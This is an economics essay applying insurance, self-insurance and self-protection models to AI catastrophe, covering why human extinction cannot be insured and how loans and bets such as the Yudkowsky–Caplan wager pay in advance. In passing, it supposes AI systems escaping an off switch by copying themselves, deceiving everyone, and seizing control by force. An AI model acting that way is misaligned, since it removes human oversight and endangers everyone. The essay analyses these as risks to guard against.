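# Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection against AI catastrophe

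## Three ways to deal with a possible loss

Economists distinguish three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Insurance pays out after the loss, self-insurance makes the loss smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. For a homeowner worried about fire, these could be an insurance policy, sprinklers and new wiring. Ehrlich and Becker (1972) put all three into one model of choice in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, which started a literature that is still growing. Peter (2024) surveys that literature in *The economics of self-protection* and repeats a colleague's verdict that the 1972 paper may count as the first theoretical article on risk management.

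The same three responses exist, at least in principle, for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. A developer could buy liability cover, a government could keep hospitals and power plants able to run without computers, and a laboratory could test an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. How well each response works when the loss is a national economy, or every human life, depends on details of the economic model that are easiest to see with a smaller loss, such as a house.

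### The model

Economists call each possible outcome a state of the world. The simplest version of the model has two states, a good state without the loss and a bad state with it.

Market insurance is a contract that moves money from the good state, in which no loss occurs, to the bad state, in which one does. The buyer pays a premium in both states, and the insurer pays an indemnity in the bad one. Spence and Zeckhauser's *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action* describes the same contract as an advance agreement among all the buyers that the lucky will transfer resources to the unlucky, as when homeowners' premiums pay for another buyer's burnt house.

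Self-insurance is spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens. Self-protection is spending that makes a loss less probable without changing its size. Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention and Precaution*, classify both as prevention. Unlike market insurance, neither needs a counterparty. Gill and Ilahi (2000), in *Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy*, a World Bank paper built on the 1972 model, point out that self-insurance and market insurance both shift income towards the bad state, but only market insurance spreads the risk over many people.

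Now the algebra. Write W for wealth, L for the loss and p for its probability. A utility function U translates wealth into how well off the person is, and the person chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility: the utility in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. Doing nothing yields

(1 − p)·U(W) + p·U(W − L).

Utility, U, rises with wealth, but each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. This leads to risk aversion, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average payoff.

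With market insurance, the person chooses an indemnity I, pays a premium P that depends on I, and so maximises

(1 − p)·U(W − P) + p·U(W − P − L + I).

The fair premium is p × I, the probability of the loss times the indemnity. At that price the insurer breaks even on average, with nothing left over for staff, offices or the capital it must hold against a bad year. Insurers therefore charge more, and the excess is called the loading. *Insurance and Insurance Markets* (Dionne and Harrington, 2017) explains that a risk-averse buyer insures the whole loss at the fair premium, takes partial cover above it, and buys no cover once the premium is high enough.

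At a fair price, a buyer does best with full cover. If the loss has probability p, each extra unit of wealth in the bad state, net of the premium, costs p/(1 − p) units in the good state, which is the odds of the loss. At that price, the buyer gains by moving wealth from the good state to the bad one until an extra unit is worth the same in both, which happens when wealth is the same in both.

With self-insurance, the person spends c and the loss becomes L(c), a number that falls as c rises:

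(1 − p)·U(W − c) + p·U(W − c − L(c)).

The person spends c in both the good state and the bad one. In Gill and Ilahi's example, a farmer who builds a grain store against a failed harvest has paid for it in the good years too. Spending one more unit therefore helps in the bad state only if it cuts the loss by more than one unit. Let L′(c), a negative number, be the change in the loss per extra unit spent. The person then gives up one unit in the good state to gain −L′(c) − 1 in the bad state, so each unit gained in the bad state has a price of 1/(−L′(c) − 1) units in the good state. No one quotes this price, but the person can compare it with the insurer's.

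With self-protection, the spending changes the probability instead:

(1 − p(c))·U(W − c) + p(c)·U(W − c − L).

The best c satisfies

−p′(c)·[U(W − c) − U(W − c − L)] = (1 − p)·U′(W − c) + p·U′(W − c − L).

The left side is the gain from one more unit of spending, which is the drop in probability times the gap in utility between the two states. The right side is the cost, which is the value of a unit of money averaged over both states. Anything that narrows the utility gap weakens the case for care, a point that matters later. Peter warns that expected utility may have more than one peak even when each extra unit of spending buys a smaller drop in probability and the person is risk averse, so an amount that satisfies the equation need not be the best one.

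### A worked example

Suppose a person with wealth of 100 faces a 10% chance of losing 50. Their utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, so an extra unit is worth twice as much to them at a wealth of 50 as at 100. They can buy insurance at the fair premium of 5, spend 3 on sprinklers that cut the loss to 20, or spend 3 on wiring that halves the probability of the loss. The last column of the table gives the guaranteed sum that would leave them as well off as the gamble in that row.

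| Response | Wealth, no fire | Wealth, fire | Chance of fire | Average wealth | Equivalent sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 50 | 10% | 95.0 | 93.30 |
| Fair policy, full cover | 95 | 95 | 10% | 95.0 | 95.00 |
| Self-insurance (sprinklers) | 97 | 77 | 10% | 95.0 | 94.79 |
| Self-protection (wiring) | 97 | 47 | 5% | 94.5 | 93.55 |

Doing nothing is worth 93.30 to this person, although average wealth is 95. Dionne and Harrington call the difference of 1.70 the risk premium, the most that someone would pay above the expected loss to remove a risk. This person would pay up to 6.70 for full cover.

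Suppose the insurer adds a loading of 20%, so that full cover costs 6. The person's best choice is then to insure about 32 of the 50 and bear the rest of the risk. The person would buy no insurance if the insurer charged more than about 18 per 100 of cover, where the fair price is 10.

The sprinklers and the fair policy have the same average outcome. The sprinklers cost 3 in the good state and add 27 in the bad, while the policy costs 5 and adds 45, so both add nine in the bad state for every one given up in the good. A risk-averse person slightly prefers the policy only because the sprinklers leave a gap of 20 between the two states.

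The wiring, a form of self-protection, costs 3 and lowers the expected loss by only 2.5, so a risk-neutral person would refuse it. The person with log utility narrowly accepts it. If the fire happens anyway, that person has 47, compared with 50 for someone who did nothing and also had a fire. Self-protection makes the worst outcome worse, so a stronger dislike of risk does not reliably lead people to spend more on it. This complication becomes serious when no insurance exists.

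For 3 units, the wiring would have to bring the chance of fire down from 10% to about 3.2% to be as good as the sprinklers, so it would have to cut the probability by about two-thirds to match a 60% cut in the loss. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012), a study of Americans without health insurance, gives the general rule. For a risk-averse person, the last unit worth spending on self-protection must cut the probability by a larger proportion than the last unit worth spending on self-insurance cuts the loss. This is because, even when two measures save the same amount on average, the one that shrinks the loss also narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes.

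### Substitutes, complements and moral hazard

Ehrlich and Becker's best-known results concern what happens to one response when another becomes available or changes price.

Market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, and in the example the effect is large. At a 20% loading, the person buys cover of about 32 if sprinklers are unavailable, but installs sprinklers and buys cover of about 2 if they are available. At the fair price, the person would be indifferent between full cover alone and sprinklers plus full cover for the remaining loss, since both leave 95.

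Market insurance becomes more attractive when the loss is rarer. If the chance of fire were 1% instead of 10%, the fair premium for full cover would fall to 0.5, but the sprinklers would still cost 3. Gill and Ilahi count this among the main results of the 1972 model: people should rely on the market for rare losses and on self-insurance for frequent ones. Yet Ehrlich and Yin report that only 17% of California's homeowners had earthquake insurance, and they argue that going without can be rational even for the risk averse. An insurer that charges one price to a whole pool of customers overcharges those at lower risk, who may then leave the market altogether if they have good private alternatives.

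Ehrlich and Yin show that, for a given amount of market insurance, more self-insurance lowers the best amount of self-protection, and vice versa. For example, sprinklers are worth less when a fire is less likely.

Market insurance can either weaken or strengthen the incentive for self-protection. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, describe both effects. Insurance narrows the gap in wealth between the two states, so a person gains less from avoiding the bad one. But if the insurer charges careful customers less, self-protection also lowers the premium. Gill and Ilahi give the example of a lightning rod, which makes damage from lightning less likely and so earns the owner a cheaper policy.

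The second force can outweigh the first. Suppose the loss of 50 has a 90% chance of happening, and a device costing 2 would reduce that to 85%. Without insurance, the person wouldn't buy the device. It would lower the equivalent sure sum from 53.6 to 53.4, because the person will probably suffer the loss anyway and would then be poorer for having bought it. Now suppose an insurer sells full cover at the fair price and takes the device into account. The device lowers the premium from 45 to 42.5, saving 2.5 for an outlay of 2, so the person buys it, and insurance has increased prevention. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, calls this possibility surprising, and it does run against the usual suspicion that cover makes people careless.

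That suspicion is correct when the insurer cannot see whether the customer takes care. Suppose the risk is again 10%, but the wiring costs 2 instead of 3. If the insurer inspects the house, a fully insured person who does the work pays a premium of 2.5 and ends with 95.5, compared with 95 without the work. If the insurer does not inspect, the premium is 5 either way. The person would end with 93 after the work and 95 without it, and so leaves the old wiring in place. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. It doesn't require dishonesty, and it arises when the premium does not depend on what the customer does.

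Not every fall in prevention under insurance deserves the label, though. At the original cost of 3, the wiring would not be worth buying for an insured person even if the insurer could observe everything, because it would save only 2.5 in premium. The uninsured person wanted it only to reduce a risk that insurance removes more cheaply.

Insurers protect themselves against moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) explain that complete insurance would leave people no incentive to avoid the accident, so competitive markets usually offer incomplete cover. Some economists had argued that this outcome is efficient because competing insurers strike the right balance between the benefit of cover and the reduction in customers' care, but Arnott and Stiglitz reject that argument entirely.

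Moral hazard can also arise without an insurance company. American hospitals must treat emergency patients whether or not they can pay, and Ehrlich and Yin describe this safety net as self-insurance at zero cost, which predictably leads to free-riding. The same could happen with any company that counts on a government to cover its worst losses.

### The other meaning of self-insurance

People who work in insurance give "self-insurance" a different meaning. To them, a company self-insures when it buys a smaller policy, or none, and sets aside its own money to pay future claims. Porat, Spiegel and colleagues use the term this way in *Market Insurance Versus Self Insurance*, which criticises American tax practice. They write that the Internal Revenue Service treats market insurance as the only visible way of shifting risk, and therefore the only one that deserves a tax deduction.

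Setting money aside to cover one's own losses is more clearly called risk retention. The money doesn't make a fire any smaller, and it determines who pays for the damage only until the fund runs out. An AI company that earmarks investors' money for lawsuits is retaining risk.

Some economists blur the boundary between insurance and self-insurance. Gill and Ilahi count precautionary saving as self-insurance, and Ehrlich and Yin count medical savings accounts, because savings, like an insurance policy, provide income when a loss occurs. This may be harmless for one household, but for a catastrophe it hides the most important distinction, between spending that reduces the world's losses and spending that only shifts the burden. "Self-insurance" without a qualifier is best kept for spending that reduces the losses.

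### A sprinkler, a lock, a vaccine and an off switch

The definitions are less clear when applied to actual objects. Sprinklers are an easy example of self-insurance, because they limit what a fire burns but don't stop it from starting. They can also fail, which adds a third possible outcome in which the owner has paid for them and still loses everything. Insurance is more useful to the owner in that outcome than it was before they bought the sprinklers, so the result that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes depends on the sprinklers working.

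A lock is close to pure self-protection because it makes burglary less likely but does little for a household once the burglar is inside. Since 1999 Dutch law has required burglary-proof windows and doors in all newly built homes, and Vollaard and van Ours (2011) used the change as a natural experiment. They found that burglary in new homes fell from 1.1% to 0.8% a year, a reduction they put at 26%. The case also shows that the state can impose self-protection. The Dutch rule covered every new home, including many at low risk, and Vollaard and van Ours still judged that its benefits to society probably exceed its costs.

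Vaccination can be both self-protection and self-insurance. Peter lists it as prevention in the strict sense because it makes illness less likely, but many vaccines also make the illness milder in those who catch it. Ehrlich and Yin note that some preventive measures reduce both probability and severity. For such measures, a single outlay c lowers both p and L.

An off switch, meaning any dependable way for people to halt an AI system, can be self-protection or self-insurance depending on when someone uses it. It is self-protection if operators halt a system that has begun to behave strangely before it harms anyone, and self-insurance if they limit the damage by halting a system that is already spreading through other people's computers. It is neither if nobody notices in time or if the system has copied itself somewhere the switch does not reach. Because self-insurance and self-protection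 can replace each other, a team that trusts its switch may test less beforehand, which is sensible only if the switch is as good as the team believes.

Part of the ambiguity comes from having only two states. Peter also describes a three-state model, with no loss, a small loss and a large one. A switch that turns a large loss into a small one reduces L in the two-state model. In the three-state model, it lowers the probability of the large loss and raises that of the small one by the same amount. Peter still counts this as self-protection, as long as the total probability of some loss does not rise. Neither description is wrong, but any "probability of catastrophe" depends on where one state ends and the next begins.

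Who can pay for a measure depends on how many people it protects. A sprinkler protects one building, and the building's owner pays for it. Dams and national defence are public goods that protect everybody behind them. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, observe that such goods are valuable mainly as insurance against hazards, and that they can either lower the odds of harm or limit it. Most measures against a worldwide danger are also public goods, so the party protecting itself may be a whole country or all countries together.

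The following sections replace the loss of the house with an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a society or the whole world that advanced AI systems cause, or that people cause with their help. It might be a pandemic from a pathogen designed with an AI system's assistance, a long failure of power and payment networks after automated attacks, or the loss of human control over systems that pursue their own ends. The model treats two kinds of catastrophe very differently. Extinction leaves no human alive. A survivable catastrophe, however large, leaves people and at least some institutions, such as courts, banks or governments, so there are still people who are worse off and someone who might compensate them. An event that killed a billion people would therefore count as survivable. The algebra requires a person in the bad state with some wealth left, so the distinction depends on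 that and not on how terrible the event would be.

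## Why no policy can cover human extinction

An insurance policy is a promise to pay money if a loss occurs. The promise is worth something only if, after the loss, someone can still pay, the beneficiary is alive to receive the money, and there is something to buy with it. Human extinction would remove all three conditions. Levine (2025) writes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, a Bloomberg newsletter, that nobody would pay for the end of humanity because nobody would be around to sue.

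### A payer, a beneficiary and a use for money

Insurers hold most of their assets as claims on other people. A bond is a government's or a company's promise to repay, and a share is a slice of a company's future profits, so both are worthless once nobody works, borrows or buys. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) notes in a footnote that a fair premium depends on there being a large group of potential insurers whose combined wealth is the same in every state of the world. That assumption is already doubtful for a worldwide loss that leaves survivors, and it fails for extinction.

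No policy can cover human extinction because nobody would be left to receive the payout. Life insurance works because the money goes to someone who outlives the policyholder, usually a spouse or a child. Even a disaster that killed everyone in a town would leave relatives and creditors elsewhere who could be paid.

Even if the insurer's assets and the beneficiary both survive, a payout must also be useful to the person who receives it. Suppose an insurer kept its reserves as gold in a vault, and the only person alive after the catastrophe held both a policy and the key. The survivor could collect the gold but couldn't buy anything with it, because money is useful only when other people will exchange goods and labour for it.

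No policy can cover human extinction because nobody would be left to pay, even if insurers knew its exact probability. Missing data is a real but secondary difficulty. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, contrasts house fires, which strike about 1 home in 300 each year, with species-ending risks, for which the record is very thin. Insurers can price the first but can only guess at the second.

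An insurer might be glad to sell extinction cover, since it would never face a claim. The fair premium is therefore zero, whatever the probability of extinction, and competition would push the price down to the cost of the paperwork. A law requiring AI developers to buy such cover would add almost nothing to their costs and give them no reason to be more careful. This is why some proposals instead have developers pay people before any catastrophe, under a different kind of contract.

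### Insuring what money cannot replace

The problems so far are all on the supply side, but demand is a problem too. Cook and Graham's model gives good reason to think that nobody would want extinction cover even if a rich and honest insurer on another planet guaranteed the payment.

The house-fire model used one utility function for both states, so at a given level of wealth, an extra unit of wealth was worth the same to a person whether or not the house had burned. Arrow had made the same assumption in earlier work, but in *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles* (1973) he let the value of extra income vary with the state. Cook and Graham studied the same question for things the market cannot replace, such as family snapshots, a pet, good health, or the life of a spouse or child.

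They call a thing irreplaceable if its owner sees no equivalent for sale, or would not buy the equivalent after receiving full compensation. Their example of the latter is a woman who inherits a diamond brooch that she could sell for $200 and replace for $500. If she values it at an amount between the two, she would not buy another after a theft, even if she were given $500.

Write U₁(W) for a person's utility when they keep the thing and U₀(W) for their utility when they lose it. At any level of wealth they would rather keep it, so U₁(W) is larger than U₀(W). In each state extra money helps, though by less and less. Cook and Graham define two ways of putting a price on the thing. The ransom R(W) is the most that the person would pay to avoid losing it:

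U₀(W) = U₁(W − R(W)).

The compensation C(W) is the smallest payment that would make up for losing it:

U₀(W + C(W)) = U₁(W).

If no sum would make up for it, C(W) is infinite.

Now let the person move wealth between the two states on fair terms. With p for the probability of the loss, W for average wealth, and W₀ and W₁ for wealth in the two states, the budget constraint is

p·W₀ + (1 − p)·W₁ = W.

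Within that budget the person maximises p·U₀(W₀) + (1 − p)·U₁(W₁). An extra unit in the lost state costs p/(1 − p) units in the kept state, which is again the odds of the loss. The probabilities cancel, and the best plan satisfies

U₀′(W₀) = U₁′(W₁).

An extra unit of money must be worth the same in both states. For the house, the two utility functions are identical, so wealth must be equal in both states, which requires full cover. For an irreplaceable thing, the functions differ, so the condition no longer requires equal wealth or equal wellbeing.

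Full insurance of an irreplaceable thing would pay so much after a loss that the person would not mind whether they lost or kept it. Cook and Graham prove that people will buy less than this, even at a fair price, whenever the ransom they would pay for the thing rises with their wealth. That seems to be the usual case, and Cook and Graham write that they could not think of a clear example of the opposite. People stop short because a fully insured person would have much more money after losing the thing than if they had kept it. An extra unit of money would do them more good if they kept the thing, so they gain by buying less insurance.

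How much money people move between outcomes depends on how much the loss lowers the value of money to them. Some people will insure only the financial part of the loss. Cook and Graham give the example of a household that insures each member for that person's net contribution to its finances, plus funeral expenses. The best amount of insurance for a dependent child is then negative. Others will go further and bet that the loss won't happen. A person who buys an annuity, which pays an income only while the holder is alive, makes this kind of bet on their own life, giving up money if they die to have more if they live.

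In one example from Cook and Graham's appendix, utility is a weight times the logarithm of wealth, and the weight is smaller after the loss. The best plan then makes wealth in each state proportional to that state's weight. The table applies this example to the earlier figures, a wealth of 100 and a 10% chance of the loss, and assumes that the loss does no financial damage.

| Weight on money after the loss (before = 1) | Wealth if lost | Wealth if kept |
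|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 52.6 | 105.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 111.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 111.1 |

People can decline to insure something they care about deeply. Parents who buy no insurance on a child's life would still give almost anything to save the child. How much people would pay for protection therefore has to be calculated separately from how much they would pay for insurance.

Real customers do not always behave this way. Hsee and Kunreuther (2000), in *The Affection Effect in Insurance Decisions*, found that people are more willing to insure an object the more affection they have for it, even when the compensation is the same. Standard decision theories do not predict this. People may want the payout partly as consolation. This counts against the model as a description of how people buy insurance, but it does little to support extinction cover, because nobody would be left to receive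 the consolation.

### Money in the extinction state

The last row of the table goes beyond Cook and Graham, who assume that money has some value whether or not the loss occurs. Applying their model to extinction means setting the value of an extra unit of money after the loss to zero at every level of wealth. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture contains the same idea in a standard welfare formula, which multiplies the utility of consumption at each date by a survival term. The term is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, so consumption after extinction adds nothing.

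The condition of equal marginal value then has no solution, because money is worth something only if humanity survives. A person does best by moving all their wealth into that state. With p = 0.1 and wealth of 100, fair terms would give them 100/0.9, or about 111, if humanity survives and nothing if it does not. An annuity similarly moves a person's wealth into the state where that person survives. If ten people put in 100 each and one dies, the other nine share 1,000 and get about 111 each.

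The dead have no use for money, so extinction should not be modelled as extreme poverty. When utility is the logarithm of wealth, the value of an extra unit grows without limit as wealth falls towards zero. Setting wealth to zero after extinction therefore implies that a single penny would then be infinitely valuable, and that extinction cover is the best possible purchase. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) has a version of this problem. AI agents wrote everything except the preface, and their model sets consumption to zero after extinction. In the preface, Chen lists this among the agents' minor errors and writes that consumption in extinction is "more cleanly modeled as undefined, not zero".

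### Why the price is zero

An annuity works because people die at different times, so those who die early leave money for those who live longer. In an extinction everyone dies together, so nobody leaves money to survivors. To have 111 instead of 100 if humanity survives, a person needs a counterparty who will give up 11 in that case in return for 100 after extinction, when nobody could use it.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, so a claim to one unit of money after extinction starts at its fair price of 0.1. Everybody tries to sell 100 of these claims to raise 10, which they would spend on extra wealth in the surviving world. Nobody buys, even when sellers cut the price to 0.05 and then to 0.01. The price settles only at zero, where people no longer care whether they sell. The claims then raise no money, so everyone who survives has the 100 they started with. The model gives this result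 for any probability of extinction, because money after extinction is worthless to everyone in it. At a 50% chance, each survivor would have 200 if the claims sold at their fair price, but the claims would still sell for nothing.

Insurance prices normally reflect the chance of the insured event, but they could not do so for extinction. *Robots took most jobs insurance*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes splitting each share of a broad index fund into two claims. One becomes the share if robots take most jobs by some date, and the other becomes the share if they don't. Workers would buy the first claim as insurance, and investors would buy the second. The two prices must add up to the price of the whole share, and they would move with the chance of the event. The scheme works because unemployed workers would still need to eat and the fund would still own assets. If the event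 were extinction instead, nobody would be left to use the first claim, so it would be worth nothing and the second would sell at the price of the whole share, whether the risk was one in ten or one in ten million.

In another post, *Refuge Markets*, Hanson argues more generally that speculators cannot be relied on to predict human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect on a winning bet. Cook and Graham had noticed a mild form of the same problem among sports fans. A fan's bet may not reflect what they think of the odds, because it may depend on how much a win is worth to them.

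Investors who think the risk of catastrophe is high can therefore behave like those who don't. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, describes a note by Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at BCA Research. He put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear conflict in the coming year at 10%, but advised clients to "stay bullish on stocks". He saw no point in preparing a portfolio for such a war, because every other asset would fall too. So rising share prices are poor evidence that investors think the world is safe.

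The share prices of AI companies are also hard to interpret. In Chen's model, people buy AI stocks partly as a hedge against a sudden advance in AI that takes away much of their income, because AI companies would then pay larger dividends. This demand raises the price of AI stocks relative to other stocks. A higher chance that the advance kills everyone narrows that gap, because the hedge is useful only if people survive. A small gap could therefore mean that investors expect little disruption or that they fear extinction. This result rests on simple reasoning, but Chen warns that another of the paper's propositions is false when the model includes extinction risk.

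Extinction risk may still affect interest rates, because they reflect how people value money now against money later. *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro 2005) models an economy that faces two kinds of disaster: a slump like the Great Depression and the end of the world. A higher chance of a slump widens the gap between the expected return on shares and the return on safe bonds. A higher chance of the end of the world leaves that gap unchanged, because both assets would be destroyed alike. It raises both returns by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of annual risk, because investors who may not live to collect demand more. Many other things move interest rates too, so it would be hard to infer the risk from them. The effect exists only because lenders and borrowers trade money today for money later, and a contract that pays early relies on the same trade.

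### Borderline cases

The argument applies to the death of every human being, and it weakens at different points if some part of that description changes.

Suppose that a pandemic designed with the help of AI killed 99% of people. About 80 million would survive, so the catastrophe would count as survivable and there would again be demand for cover. Each person would have a 1% chance of surviving the pandemic. If money is useless to the dead and survivors value it as before, the table's row with a weight of 0.01 applies. On fair terms, the best plan leaves a person with 111.0 if the pandemic never comes and 1.1 if it does. People whose savings would lose more than 99% of their value would want to buy cover, and people whose savings would lose less would want to sell it. Claims on this catastrophe would have a positive price if someone could honour them.

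It is harder to say what survivors could use. They might inherit more land and buildings than they could look after, and lack food, power and medicine. Hanson proposes promising people a place in a refuge instead of money. He imagines a refuge in a mine, with years of food and places for forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Speculators would trade tickets for the amateur places years in advance, and some tickets would be valid only if, for example, the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. Since a ticket keeps its value until very close to the disaster, its price could reveal what speculators expect. Hanson adds that ticket sales would not pay for the refuge, and one reader objected that in a real crisis those in power would confiscate the tickets. A refuge would also not make people more rational about existential risks. The forum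 post *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that although many such risks are survivable or slow, and markets might not collapse entirely, people are so irrational about them, and markets correct this so little, that the prices would be unreliable.

In another case, many people survive but the courts and the insurer's assets do not. A reader of the online publication AI Frontiers made this objection to a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, which would pay out after a court ruling or a measurable event. After the catastrophes people have in mind, the reader wrote, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry". In pricing assets, Barro treats this case the same as the end of the world, because investors lose just as much if everybody defaults and nobody's property rights hold. The two cases are very different for the people involved. Survivors would badly want an indemnity that nobody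 could supply, whereas extinction cover would fail even if the insurer could always pay.

Only an extreme disaster leads to that point, as Barro's historical examples show. In seven countries, including Germany, Japan and France, output per person fell by between 45% and 64% during the Second World War. Even so, outright default was not typical of the twenty advanced economies he examined, and France honoured even the debts of the Vichy government. Lenders' largest losses came from inflation. German government bills, for example, lost about 16% a year in real terms between 1914 and 1918. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds, Swiss bank accounts and human capital would do better in such times. None of these depends on a ruined government repaying its debts.

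A buyer may also care about other people, which is why life insurance exists. Cook and Graham cite the economist E. J. Mishan's extreme example of a destitute man whom others might persuade to sacrifice his life for his starving family. Money paid after his death has value to him because his family can spend it. After extinction no family is left to spend it, so a policy is of no more use to a loving parent than to someone with no dependents.

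Concern for unborn generations gives a person a much stronger reason to pay for prevention, but no reason to buy insurance. Leigh's lecture describes a missing market for survival, because future people cannot vote, buy insurance, sue for damages, or compensate anyone for protecting them. A person who counts the loss of those future lives will regard extinction as far worse than a person who counts only the deaths of the living. In the model this widens the gap between U₁ and U₀, but U₀ stays flat because no payment after extinction could bring the missing generations into existence. Someone who cared about wild animals that might outlive humanity would also have no reason to buy insurance, unless something remained that could spend money on the animals' behalf.

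If AI systems outlasted humanity and went on owning companies and trading with each other, there would be a solvent payer, a beneficiary of sorts and a use for money. Most people would still get nothing out of a payment to a machine after everyone had died, but a few might value one. One comment on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, holds that after a thousand years it makes no difference whether the culture that follows ours is human or AI. A person who thought so might want to leave money to AI successors, and would then be willing to buy the claims that everybody else wanted to sell.

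An AI system able to own property could also buy a claim payable after the last human died, and the claim's value to it would depend on how humanity ended. Another commenter describes AIs that gradually outbid people for every resource without breaking any law. If contracts remained in force throughout, the claim would be worth something to an AI, and selling such claims would give AIs a financial interest in human extinction. If AIs instead seized control by force, they could take whatever people left behind and would have little reason to pay for it in advance. In either case, the price would depend on the number and wealth of such buyers and whether they expected property rights to last, as well as on the probability of extinction.

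## Contracts that pay before the catastrophe

A claim to money after extinction is worthless, but money today is useful even to people who expect the world to end soon. Someone who fears extinction can therefore receive money now from someone who thinks it unlikely, and repay a larger sum later if humanity survives. This reverses the order of ordinary insurance, in which the worried party pays first and collects after the disaster.

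### The break-even repayment

Suppose a pessimist receives one dollar now and promises to repay R dollars in T years if the world survives. Let p be the pessimist's estimate of the chance of extinction before then. Let r be the annual interest rate they would accept on an ordinary loan if survival were certain. The expected repayment is (1 − p)·R, so the pessimist breaks even when

(1 − p)·R = (1 + r)^T, or R = (1 + r)^T/(1 − p).

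Any smaller repayment is a good deal for the pessimist. If r is zero, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will promise up to $1.11 per dollar, and someone who puts it at 50% will promise up to $2. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, write on the Effective Altruism Forum that a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year, and expects the same income if it doesn't happen, would repay up to $20 on a $10 loan. The table sets r at 2%.

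| Chance of extinction before repayment | Repayment after 1 year | Repayment after 10 years | Annual rate over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.35 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 2.04 | 2.44 | 9.3% |

The minimum repayment an optimist needs usually doesn't depend on their own p, because their alternative is to buy a government bond, which would also be worthless after extinction. Both investments pay only if the world survives, so the optimist gains whenever the repayment exceeds the bond's return. With bonds at 2%, an optimist profits from any ten-year repayment above 1.22 times the upfront payment, and a pessimist with p = 50% accepts anything below 2.44 times. The repayment they agree on depends on bargaining as well as belief.

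Default makes the price even harder to interpret. If there is a 20% chance that the borrower won't repay even if the world survives, the lender needs a promise of 1.22/0.8, or about 1.52. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will promise only 1.35, so the two cannot trade even though they disagree about extinction. Impatience can instead raise the promised repayment without any fear of extinction. Someone who needs cash badly enough to pay 9.3% a year for it will promise 2.44.

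### The Yudkowsky–Caplan bet

The best-known contract of this kind is a bet that the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030.

Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky or his heir would therefore still owe the money after an AI-made pandemic that killed 99% of people. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world, but not if someone merely builds and releases an AI that then ends it. If everyone still seems to be alive and nobody knows of anything like artificial general intelligence, Caplan wins, even if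 an AI might be deceiving them all. A third party can settle ambiguous cases, and the two men will agree on another price index if the official one becomes useless. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

Caplan regards his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates (after inflation) stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, given that nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Financially, the bet hardly differs from a loan. If Yudkowsky's own r was 2%, he breaks even at a 35% chance of extinction by 2030. The break-even chance falls to 17% if his r was 4%, and to zero if it was 5.5%.

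Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he also made the bet because he kept losing bets while Caplan kept winning them, and he wanted to use this pattern by betting that the world would end. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of the odds. Another reader raised the credit risk, since a borrower who is sure the world will end has little reason to save for the repayment.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Doubling money in under four years takes a real return of at least 19% a year, and a borrower with an r of 2% breaks even at about a 46% chance of extinction. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar deal that Colbourn had already accepted. The lender sent €10,000 to PauseAI,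 a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn or his heirs will owe €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. The lender put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, and would have profited from any return higher than that of bonds. The return of about 20% a year is therefore evidence about Colbourn, but it is almost no guide to the lender's estimate.

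Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they obviously should. A simple calculation suggests they should borrow a more modest amount. Someone with logarithmic utility, the same income this year and next, and access to interest-free loans should borrow a fraction p/(2 − p) of a year's income, where p is the chance of extinction between the two years. That is a third of a year's income if p is 50%, and about 5% if p is 10%. The amount is limited because they must repay the loan from next year's income if the world survives. Caplan's point still has some force against people who claim that the chance of extinction within a few years is 50% or more, because borrowing a third of a year's income would be noticeable.

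### Betting against the stock market

Sceptics also ask why people who expect doom do not sell shares short. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys another to return to the lender. The sale brings in cash at once, and the debt would disappear if the world ended, but the broker holds the cash as security and demands more if the price rises. The short seller can't spend the money in the meantime and profits only if prices fall while there is still time to collect.

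That rules out the scenario many pessimists have in mind, in which AI makes companies richer for years and then kills everyone quickly. If a $100 share rises by 20% a year for four years, the short seller has lost $107 when the catastrophe comes, and may have run out of money before then. The trade suits someone who expects investors to get scared early, for example after a smaller disaster. So pessimists who expect visible warnings need a reason for never hedging against them, but those who expect a sudden end do not.

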